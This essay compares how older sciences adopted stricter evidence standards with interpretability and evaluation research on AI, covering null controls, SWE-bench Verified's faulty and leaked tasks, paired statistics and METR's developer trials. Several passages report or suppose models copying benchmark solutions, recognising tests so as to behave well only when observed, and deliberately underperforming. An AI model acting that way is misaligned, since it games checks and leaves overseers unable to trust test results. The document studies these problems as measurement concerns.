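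Others doubt that readable neurons would make models understandable. In the MIT Technology Review report, Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

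Superposition may also exist in one part of a model and not in another. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that packing extra concepts into neurons would create too much interference. But Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass information. If that is right, researchers would still need tools for untangling the residual stream even if they could read the neurons.

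### What would settle the dispute

A fair test of the 90% figure would start with a written rule for what counts as one job. Judges would then apply the rule to randomly chosen neurons from the trained network, neurons from a network with random weights, and random combinations of the trained network's neurons, without knowing which were which. If they found one job in 90% of the trained network's neurons and 85% of the random combinations, the 90% figure would mean very little. A score of 30% for the combinations would support Cammarata. Tigges and colleagues already use random directions as a baseline in one model, so the approach is practical.

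The test should also include weak activations and texts chosen to expose errors in the descriptions. Anyone can find something two objects have in common after seeing both, so the V-shape explanation needs to predict new cases. If it is right, pictures of V shapes that are neither cats nor cars should activate the neuron, and cats and cars drawn without a V should not. inneratom-ai's planned labelling study of the 90% claim could be a useful start if it includes controls like these.

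No labelling study can show whether understanding individual neurons leads to understanding whole models. To find out, researchers would have to use what they know about the neurons to predict how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested, and do so more accurately than someone who has only seen its earlier behaviour.

Neurons could be useful even while the dispute is unsettled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A safety team that already has such examples would therefore do better to train a classifier. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

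### Proposed reforms and who has adopted them

Critics largely agree on what researchers should report. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to test each finding against a suitable null control, state how uncertain it is, and say whether the claim is about what a network contains or what it uses. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to repeat their circuit searches on resampled data and measure how similar the resulting circuits are. Much of the demand for these practices comes from one research group in Grenoble, which produced both papers.

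These checks take little compute for probes, because researchers can reuse recorded activity and don't need to retrain the model. A null control for a sparse autoencoder takes more, because researchers have to train a second autoencoder on the random network. They also have to choose a null control, and a weak one makes a finding look better. For example, randomising every weight is a weaker control than randomising only the later layers, because it also removes the information in the model's initial representation of words. That information accounted for most of the effect in the test with place names.

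Some researchers would rather develop better methods than work on statistics. They have a point, since better saliency methods did pass Adebayo's test, but researchers needed the test to identify them. Exploratory work is a more reasonable exception, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts it if it aims to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them.

Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. They propose a shared platform for replications, failed attempts and criticism, most of which is now scattered across forums, chat servers and social media. Experts would gradually turn lessons from this material into review guidelines, such as running every method on a random baseline and reporting randomly chosen examples instead of the best ones. Biologists agreed on similar guidelines in 2001, which set the minimum information to report about experiments that measure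 gene activity. Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create false confidence, which is also a danger with preregistration badges.

Adoption so far depends on individual researchers. Claudia Shi and colleagues published statistical tests for circuits in 2024, and Second Look Research replicates interpretability and AI safety studies. The recent work on neurons includes random baselines and comparisons with simpler methods. But according to Lan and colleagues, the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced standard, so an author who skips the controls can usually still publish.

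## Evaluation research: what test scores show about AI systems

Evaluation researchers avoid many of the problems that interpretability researchers face, because anyone can check whether a model answered a question correctly. It is harder to say what correct answers show about the model, yet companies such as OpenAI use evaluation results to help decide whether to release a model.

### From a question to a score

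Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides benchmarking into a quality to measure, tasks, a scoring rule and a claim about the result. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the official one. A developer whose model gets 95% may then claim that the model can reason mathematically.

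Each step can fail. People disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" means, so two benchmarks can use it for different things. The tasks may be unrepresentative. For example, exams taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, and a model that does well on them may struggle with larger ones. A scoring rule can reject a correct answer because of its format. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns against interpreting some measurements when the scoring program can read fewer than 95% of the answers, because the measurements then reflect the program more than the model. Even a perfect score on school problems may not support a broad claim about reasoning, especially if the model saw the problems in training.

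Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. To see how much attention researchers pay to construct validity, Bean's team had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, nearly all published between 2020 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the quality | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
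| Compare models with people | 32.4% |
| Choose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Qualities with no widely agreed meaning accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. These percentages are rough, because the reviewers often disagreed. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

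*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the review in calling many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, since a benchmark can measure the right thing even if its makers never justified it, but readers can't tell which of the unjustified benchmarks do. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) blames a narrow idea of rigour among AI researchers, who look for large benchmarks, many comparisons and correct statistics. A study can have all of these without any evidence that its benchmark measures what it claims to measure.

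### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well AI models write software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It passes if the changed code passes hidden tests based on the original fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers check each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark.

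In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

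The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for a model, and it amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its own runs of the test, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. If the other 418 tasks are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

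Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning referred to a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced specific details of some tasks or their solutions. This creates an identification problem, because a new model's higher score could reflect better programming, more exposure to the answers, or both.

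OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, but the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, the top models must have passed some broken tasks. A few of the broken tasks have tests lenient enough to pass an incomplete fix. Models may also have cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

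A fix can also pass the tests without being good enough for a project to accept. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four project maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had accepted years before, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes.

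METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68% baseline, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%. On this scale, models did about 24 percentage points worse with maintainers than with the automated tests. Without the human-written fixes as a control, the gap would have looked like 35 points, and METR would have blamed the models for the maintainers' inconsistency. The models got one attempt and no feedback, so the result doesn't show that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date.

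### Error bars and paired comparisons

Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 66. The questions are a sample of all those the test could have included, and another sample would have given different scores. If each model had answered its own separate set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to sampling) would be

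√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.66 × 0.34/100) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 percentage points. A difference generally has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, and this one is smaller than its standard error.

Both models usually answer the same questions, however, and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking at where they disagree:

| | B right | B wrong |
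|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 54 | 6 |
| **A wrong** | 12 | 28 |

The 82 questions on which both models succeed or both fail don't favour either one. B's lead comes from the other 18, which split 12 to 6. The standard error is now

√(12 + 6 − (12 − 6)²/100) / 100 = 0.042

or 4.2 points. This is a clear improvement, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the test doesn't establish that B is better. Eighteen coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about 24% of the time.

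With the same rates of success and disagreement, a 6-point lead would become significant at about 190 questions in a paired comparison, and at about 500 if the analyst ignored the pairing. Running the same 100 questions several times reduces the randomness in each model's answers, but it can't replace adding questions because it doesn't measure how the models would do on other questions.

Many real tests are smaller than the one in this example. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from several companies on 41 questions whose answers were buried in other material. Nearly every difference between companies was small enough to be sampling noise, so the study gives no ranking. Its intervals also don't account for grading mistakes, which could shift the scores.

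No one seems to have counted how often AI companies report intervals when they release a model. The nearest figure is the 16% of benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review. *MÖVE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for German public services, describes rankings without uncertainty estimates as typical of leaderboards. Missing uncertainty estimates are also a problem for forecasters. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of public evidence on 62 AI systems, lacked comparable estimates for the old and new versions of benchmarks it tried to link.

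Academic authors face some pressure to report statistical uncertainty. The author checklist attached to *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) includes a question about error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the main claims. A company announcing a model on its own website doesn't have to complete such a checklist.

### Prompts, tools and AI graders

A model's score also depends on the software around it. Most coding tests use agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, test environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and the same models scored significantly higher when retested. If one developer reports a score with its best tools and another uses a basic set-up, the difference between their scores partly reflects the tools.

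Some other differences, such as which tasks are left out, matter less than they seem to. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested one of its models on 489, because some tasks wouldn't run on their systems. When Epoch AI checked how its own 16 exclusions affected one model's score, the difference was 0.1 points.

When answers are too open-ended for a simple rule, researchers often have another AI model grade them. They should then check that the grader agrees with people, but raw agreement is a poor measure because graders can agree by chance. If two graders each mark 90% of answers as correct at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Some statistics correct for this, but Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that 26 of 55 papers on testing agents reported none of them. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share across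 the whole field could be quite different.

Some agent tests also use a model to play the customer. In one study that Caban cites, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played that part. Another study found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A do-nothing agent is the same kind of null control that exposed weak interpretability methods, and it is very easy to run. A benchmark's makers could report its score beside every other score.

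### Models that recognise tests

Safety researchers often want to know how a model will behave when nobody is checking. If a model can detect that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide. Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. In the SWE-bench task with the release notes, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This was harmless because the model was only trying to pass, but a model could use the same kind of clue to decide when to behave well.

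Running more trials doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes to be real and never in situations it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will observe misbehaviour in 1% of all tests. With 10,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.8% to 1.2%. The estimate would look precise, but the true rate in use would be about five times as high.

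Psychologists have a similar problem when participants guess the purpose of an experiment. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, compare behaviour with and without obvious clues, or study records of real use. But none of these methods proves that a model didn't recognise a test, and recognition would be hard to detect if the model left it out of its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test of ability could also lower its score by deliberately doing badly, though developers usually have more reason to worry about scores that are too high.

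### Developers who test their own products

Most published scores for leading models come from the companies that make the models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that independent checks arrive weeks to months after release. By then the company's figures have appeared in the news.

Branford and Kraft describe two cases that damaged trust. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult maths benchmark made by Epoch AI, and neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI announced a model that scored well on it. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

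These cases may not be typical. Epoch AI ran its own tests on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and compared the results with the scores developers had reported for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the reported scores were close to its own, which suggests that developers seldom inflate them. But the check can't detect whether a model saw the answers in training, because a model that had memorised them would do equally well in Epoch AI's tests. It also can't show which benchmarks a company ran but didn't report. In psychology, leaving out measures that didn't work was one of the most common questionable practices.

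Outsiders are also getting less information. The average score on an index of developers' transparency has fallen 17 points to 40 out of 100, according to VentureBeat's report on Stanford's AI Index. But METR reviews developers' own assessments of the risks their models pose, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes how companies could share more evidence, including on internal incidents. Such reviews depend on a company agreeing to take part.

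### Randomised trials of AI assistance

To find out what happens when people use a model in their work, which a benchmark can't show, researchers can randomly decide who gets AI help, or on which tasks. This randomization makes such trials the closest counterpart in evaluation to design-based economics.

The best-known study is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers described each task before that decision, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task.

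Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, which is a strong reason not to rely on people's own estimates.

Earlier trials had found large benefits. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites one in which developers with AI finished 56% faster and a set of field experiments in which they produced 26% more. Becker and colleagues point out that the first trial used a basic web server, a simple exercise that resembles many examples in a model's training data. The field experiments counted units of work, which developers can raise by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The disagreement is therefore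 partly about construct validity. The results could also all be correct, because experts who know a large project well have less to gain from AI than newcomers do.

Randomised trials are already common in this small literature. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programmers' productivity, 10 of them randomised. The studies' settings and measures varied widely, so an average of their results would be hard to interpret.

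METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) warned that these figures were unreliable and probably too low.

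By then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Holding back a few such tasks can hide a large effect. A developer might have nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the tenth task, even a perfectly run trial will find no saving, because random assignment identifies the effect only for the tasks that enter the trial.

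METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, which is weak evidence given how wrong the developers were in the first trial. Its planned alternatives all have drawbacks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but the work would be less realistic. Randomising by developer instead of by task would mean asking half of them to give up AI entirely, and even more would refuse. METR has released the data from both trials, so others can try their own corrections.

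### Preregistering experiments with AI agents

Many researchers now run behavioural experiments on AI models, for example to test whether the models share human biases. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that these experiments are unusually easy to p-hack. Researchers can choose among many models and prompts, as economists can when they use AI to turn text into data, and each new version of an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. In psychology, the cost of recruiting people at least limits how many versions researchers can try.

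To demonstrate the problem, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that all showed anchoring and present them as evidence that the finding is robust.

Vaccaro's preregistration template covers the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding answers and the instructions for any AI grader. It also requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. So far the template is a proposal to conferences, journals and funders. Vaccaro calls transparency norms for such experiments underdeveloped.

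The main objection is that preregistration is also easy to fake when experiments take so little time and money. To run a study secretly before registering it, a psychologist would have to recruit hundreds of people, but an AI researcher could do it in about an hour. The question about earlier attempts only works if researchers answer it honestly. Even in psychology, preregistration has a mixed record. Since these experiments are so easy to run, for many of them it may be better to run every reasonable version and publish the whole range of results, as Vaccaro did for anchoring. Researchers would still have to decide which versions are reasonable, and a plan made in advance would help.

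### Releasing results question by question

The paired comparison of models A and B depends on which questions each model got right, and nobody can work that out from scores of 60% and 66%. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls on researchers to publish every question, answer and score, along with the settings they used. Every test produces these records, but researchers usually discard them once they have the average.

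Such records help outsiders find faulty questions and check whether a benchmark measures one ability or several. They also make new studies possible. For example, METR could ask maintainers to review AI-written fixes because Epoch AI had kept the fixes as well as the scores.

The paper comes with an archive, OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. The archive shows that the idea is practical, but not that it has become common. Coverage ranges from 11 to 252 models per dataset, and part of the archive is older material converted from other collections.

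The most serious objection to publishing benchmark questions is that they can end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Researchers could keep the questions private and release scores by question number. Outsiders could then calculate paired standard errors, but they couldn't have discovered that a test required a function called `get_annotation`. A better compromise may be to keep questions private while a benchmark is in use and publish them when it is retired. Benchmarks stop being useful in a year or two, so the wait would be short.

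### Guidelines for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials like METR's, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Some deal with problems that older fields seldom face. For instance, a company may update a model halfway through a trial, or people in the control group may use AI anyway, so researchers should keep the model version constant and monitor which AI tools each participant uses.

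The guidelines appeared as a workshop paper, and there is little sign yet that anyone has to follow them. Researchers also disagree on terms such as "uplift". Some use it for any improvement in people's performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for studies of how AI might help someone cause harm. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

Strict standards could also make trials too slow to be useful. The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than usual. METR's 2025 result, whose confidence interval starts at 2%, would not meet it. Meeting the stricter threshold takes about 70% more data for the same chance of detecting an effect, and AI tools can change a lot while researchers collect that data. But a quick trial that gives a wrong answer may be worse than none if governments or companies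 act on it.

### Standards from government institutes

Government institutes have so far influenced practice more through tools and collaboration than through rules. The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, developed Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which Epoch AI uses for SWE-bench Verified. One of the researchers behind Bean and colleagues' review works at the institute. In 2024 the institute said that the evaluation of advanced AI had virtually no established standards of good practice, and the trial guidelines cite this assessment.

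Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but it doesn't make the test valid. Epoch AI was using Inspect when its new set-up raised the scores, and Inspect couldn't have fixed the faulty tasks. An official standard might give weak tests more authority than they deserve.

Public benchmarks also neglect some of the dangers that most worry governments. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. About 93% of the relevant coverage concerned made-up facts and reliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Developers and specialist groups do test for these abilities privately, but companies generally don't have to share that work, and a government would need access to it to set standards.

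## What the six cases have in common and where alignment research differs

The four older fields all adopted stricter standards, though by different routes and at very different speeds. Interpretability and evaluation researchers have found many faults in their own work but have no enforced standard.

| Field | What exposed the problem | Who could enforce a standard | What it cost a researcher | How visibly it beat the old practice | How long it took | What got worse |
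|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Criticism in the 1980s, and LaLonde's comparison with a trial | Journal editors and government users of research | Finding a suitable design or dropping the question | Clearly for training programmes, less so for larger questions | Just over 30 years from the criticism of the 1980s until half of applied microeconomics papers mentioned identification | Neglect of questions without a clean design |
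| Psychology | Bem, Stapel and failed replications | Journals, one at a time | Writing a plan and giving up easy positive results | Weakly | About 10 years to reach 40% of articles in six leading journals | Unearned trust in badges |
| Clinical trials | Hidden antidepressant trials | Eleven journals together, then US law | A registry entry and a fixed primary outcome | Clearly, though other changes may explain part of it | Months for registrations to surge, 10 years to cover half of published trials | More paperwork |
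| Genetics | Candidate genes that failed to replicate | Journals, funders and the consortia that held the data | Sharing data and credit | Very clearly | About 5 years | Small laboratories lost out, and samples became more European |
| Interpretability | Tests on random networks, from 2018 | Nobody yet, beyond individual reviewers | Some computing, and less impressive results | Clearly at exposing false findings, less so at producing true ones | Unfinished after 8 years | Too early to tell |
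| Evaluation | Faulty tasks and leaked answers | Nobody yet, beyond conferences and the developers themselves | Expert checks, larger tests and weaker claims | Clearly for single benchmarks | Unfinished | Too early to tell |

### Patterns and their exceptions

Standards tend to spread faster when somebody can refuse researchers something they need. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, an article about the medical editors' committee, people had argued in medical journals for more than 30 years that all trials should be published. Registrations surged within a year or so of the editors' threat to reject unregistered trials. Many trials still went unregistered, however. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which pooled 19 studies, estimates that 25% of trials published in 2005 were registered, rising to 52% in 2015. Even in ten of the highest-impact journals, 28% of trials had no registration,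 according to a 2009 study cited in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*.

Genetics is the exception, because the method spread before some editors wrote down the rule. *Guidelines for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Barsh, Copenhaver and colleagues, 2012) set out the significance threshold for the journal *PLoS Genetics* and noted that such studies had already gone "from extraordinary to commonplace" in five years.

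Geneticists didn't need much pressure, because the new method quickly produced discoveries that lasted. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* describes how a British consortium chose its threshold in 2007. It assumed that the odds of any one variant being linked to a disease were 1 to 100,000, and that its study would detect half of the real links. It wanted ten true discoveries for every false one, so the threshold α had to satisfy

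(1/100,000 × 0.5) / α = 10

which gives α = 5 × 10⁻⁷. The consortium reported 21 links, and later studies confirmed virtually all of them. Geneticists who switched also gave up very little, since a genome-wide study covers the old candidate genes too, as *Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* points out.

Preregistration became common in leading psychology journals without a comparable success. In the matched comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, preregistered studies had no fewer positive results or statistical errors than the others. Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, provides stronger evidence. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report that 16% of results were significant in preregistered studies and 46.6% in unregistered ones. Publication bias may explain part of that gap, because the unregistered studies all came from journals.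 But even if preregistration explains most of it, the benefit goes to readers, while researchers lose about two-thirds of their significant results. So even an improvement that is obvious to readers may need a gatekeeper to require it.

Cheap methods usually spread faster than expensive ones, as difference-in-differences did in economics, but some expensive methods have spread too. Geneticists adopted genome-wide studies of complex traits even though these came to need more than 100,000 people. *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025) found that the share of economics working papers using randomised trials, which are also expensive, rose from 0.8% in 2000 to 8.0% in 2023. In both fields, consortia or donors covered costs that few researchers could have met alone.

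Established researchers can change their habits, so a field may not have to wait for a new generation. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* found little difference in support for open-science practices between newcomers and published authors. The share who had ever used such a practice, such as posting data or preregistering, rose from 49% to 87% in about a decade. Retirements can't explain so fast a rise, although the figure relies on people's memories and counts anyone who had tried a practice once. Still, the slow change in economics fits the generational explanation, and *The struggle to make transparency mainstream* credits early-career researchers with leading many of the reforms in psychology.

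Stricter standards also tend to narrow what a field studies. Economists neglect questions they can't study with a clean research design, and geneticists came to rely even more on people of European descent. *Diversity in Genomic Studies* reports that this group's share of samples rose from 81% in 2016 to 86% in 2021. Trial registration seems to be an exception. A company can register a trial of almost any treatment, so the rule gives it little reason to avoid a topic.

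### Whether a crisis is necessary or sufficient

Economists changed their methods without a sudden collapse of confidence. Leamer's criticism was harsh and LaLonde's result was embarrassing, but most of the field carried on as before while a small group of labour economists developed an alternative. Genetics had no single scandal either. Candidate-gene findings kept failing to replicate, and then cheap DNA chips made a better method affordable. Geneticists moved faster than psychologists, who did have a crisis, so a field doesn't seem to need a crisis to change quickly.

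The 2008 financial crisis did little to change standards of evidence in macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. Olivier Blanchard wrote that summer that the state of macroeconomics was good, and in the autumn the financial system came close to collapse. In *Macroeconomic Research, Present and Past*, Glandon, Kuttner and colleagues (2021) read 1,894 articles from leading journals to see how research had changed since 1980. By 2016–2018, 42% of articles dealt with banks or flaws in financial markets, up from about 17% in 1990, though the rise had begun well before the crash. But fewer than 10% of articles from those years mainly aimed to measure a causal effect, and only 7% tested an economic theory against data.

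The crash had exposed a gap in the models that macroeconomists could fill without changing how they judged a model. They also had few natural experiments, because a whole economy seldom has a good comparison group. In *Convergence?*, Blanchard (2025) stands by the verdict of 2008. Blanchard surveyed 50 prominent macroeconomists, and none of the 27 who replied argued for a fundamentally different approach. All of them belonged to the mainstream, so the survey would have missed the strongest critics.

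Glandon and colleagues found that causal studies in macroeconomics had become more common since 2010, and Blanchard also sees more attention to identification. Keyword counts suggest a larger shift, partly because they include any mention of a method. Goldsmith-Pinkham also groups macroeconomics with fields such as law and economics, where design-based methods are more common.

A crisis is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a field to adopt stricter methods. It probably helps most when it discredits a specific practice and a replacement is ready. The medical editors could act within months of the paroxetine lawsuit partly because a free public registry already existed.

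### How alignment research differs

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares psychology with machine learning, the wider field that produces AI models. Researchers in both study complex systems that behave in surprising ways. But machine learning is mainly an applied discipline, so its researchers have a check that psychologists often lack, which is that a method that doesn't work tends to produce a bad product. This check is much weaker for alignment research, because a product can sell well even if the explanation of how it works is wrong or a safety test has missed a rare danger.

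Economists spent decades looking for natural experiments because they can't rerun a recession, whereas interpretability researchers can rerun a model as often as they like. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some null controls need only one run of the model per input. Being unable to run an experiment is therefore seldom the main obstacle, except for outsiders who can't get a model's weights and anyone who needs human participants. It is harder to choose experiments that could prove an explanation wrong.

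Models also go out of date within months. In 2026 the SCORE teams published replications of papers from 2009 to 2018, but such a delay matters less when the subjects are people. METR's comparison of AI-written code with maintainers' standards appeared in the same year, and every model in it is already outdated. Repeating a study on the same model can confirm the original result, but a developer needs to know whether it holds for the next model. Standardising a procedure that anyone can rerun on each new model is therefore more useful than certifying individual findings. Rapid turnover may also help reformers. Researchers who have to learn new tools every year can pick up a better method without waiting for an older generation to retire, so the adoption threshold may matter less than it did in older fields.

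Much alignment research appears as preprints, forum essays or posts on company websites. No journal has as much power over AI companies as the medical editors had over drug companies. Conferences have some influence over academics, but a company can announce a result to the whole field without submitting it anywhere.

In alignment research, the company that developed a model often also writes the study and owns the data. Drug companies also test their own products, but they need a regulator's approval to sell a drug, and anyone can see when a registered trial has no results. If an AI developer runs a safety test and never mentions it, there is usually no public record of it.

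Much interpretability research is exploratory too. Researchers often examine a model without knowing what they will find, so they have no hypothesis to register. This is a normal way to begin, and strict rules could discourage it. The danger is that a developer may later rely on an exploratory finding as though it had passed a test.

### Matching the tools to the problems

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an interpretability finding can fail. The estimate may depend on chance or on the researcher's choices. Even the best available explanation may fit the network badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Or the measurement may not match the claim, as when a probe detects information that the network never uses. Preregistration limits the researcher's choices, so it addresses only part of the first problem and none of the other three.

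| Problem | Tool that fits | What preregistration alone would do |
|---|---|---|
| A method finds explanations in networks that have learned nothing | Null controls | Produce the same false explanation on schedule |
| Several explanations fit the evidence | Interventions for which the explanations predict different results | Leave the explanations tied |
| Results depend on small technical choices | Running every reasonable version and reporting the range | Fix one version and hide the range |
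| A developer can pick the most reassuring safety test | Advance specification, with an outside check | Help, if the developer can't secretly run the test first |
| A benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests | Validity evidence | Make a misleading score look more rigorous |

A null control has to match the claim being tested. Randomising a whole network tests whether training mattered at all. A researcher can randomise only one block of layers to test whether that block matters, or use copies of the network saved partway through training to find out when an ability appeared.

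A narrow plan can even make it harder to tell explanations apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that removing a test never reduces the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In the example with two redundant components, a researcher who registered only one experiment, switching off B, would find that the network still worked. That result fits both "only A matters" and "A or B is enough". The researcher needs a second experiment, switching off only A, to separate these explanations, so a good plan would require both experiments.

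Advance specification is most useful for confirmatory safety tests, whose results help decide whether a developer releases a model. The incentive here is often the reverse of the one in psychology. Psychologists usually want to find an effect, so their reforms guard against false positives. A developer usually hopes that a safety test will find nothing, and a small test makes that more likely. If a model misbehaves in one case out of 1,000, the chance that 500 independent trials reveal no misbehaviour is

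0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

or 61%. It takes about 3,000 trials to bring that chance down to 5%. A stricter significance threshold, which served geneticists well, would only make it harder to establish that a model is dangerous.

Trying several versions of a test makes false reassurance more likely. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one version. A developer who tries ten independent versions has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass to report. A useful plan would therefore state the number of trials, the prompts and tools, how hard the testers will try to bring out a dangerous ability, and what result would stop the release. Dating the plan is weak protection, because a developer can run most tests in private within hours and write the plan afterward. It would be safer for an outside group to hold the test questions until the model is ready, or to run the test itself.

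Benchmarks need evidence that higher scores correlate with the quality they are supposed to measure. Evaluators can check the tasks by hand, run an agent that does nothing, and compare scores with an outcome people care about, as METR did when it asked maintainers which fixes they would accept. Preregistration can't replace these checks, because a developer could have registered every detail of a SWE-bench Verified run and the faulty tests would still have rejected working code.

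## What could trigger a shift in alignment research

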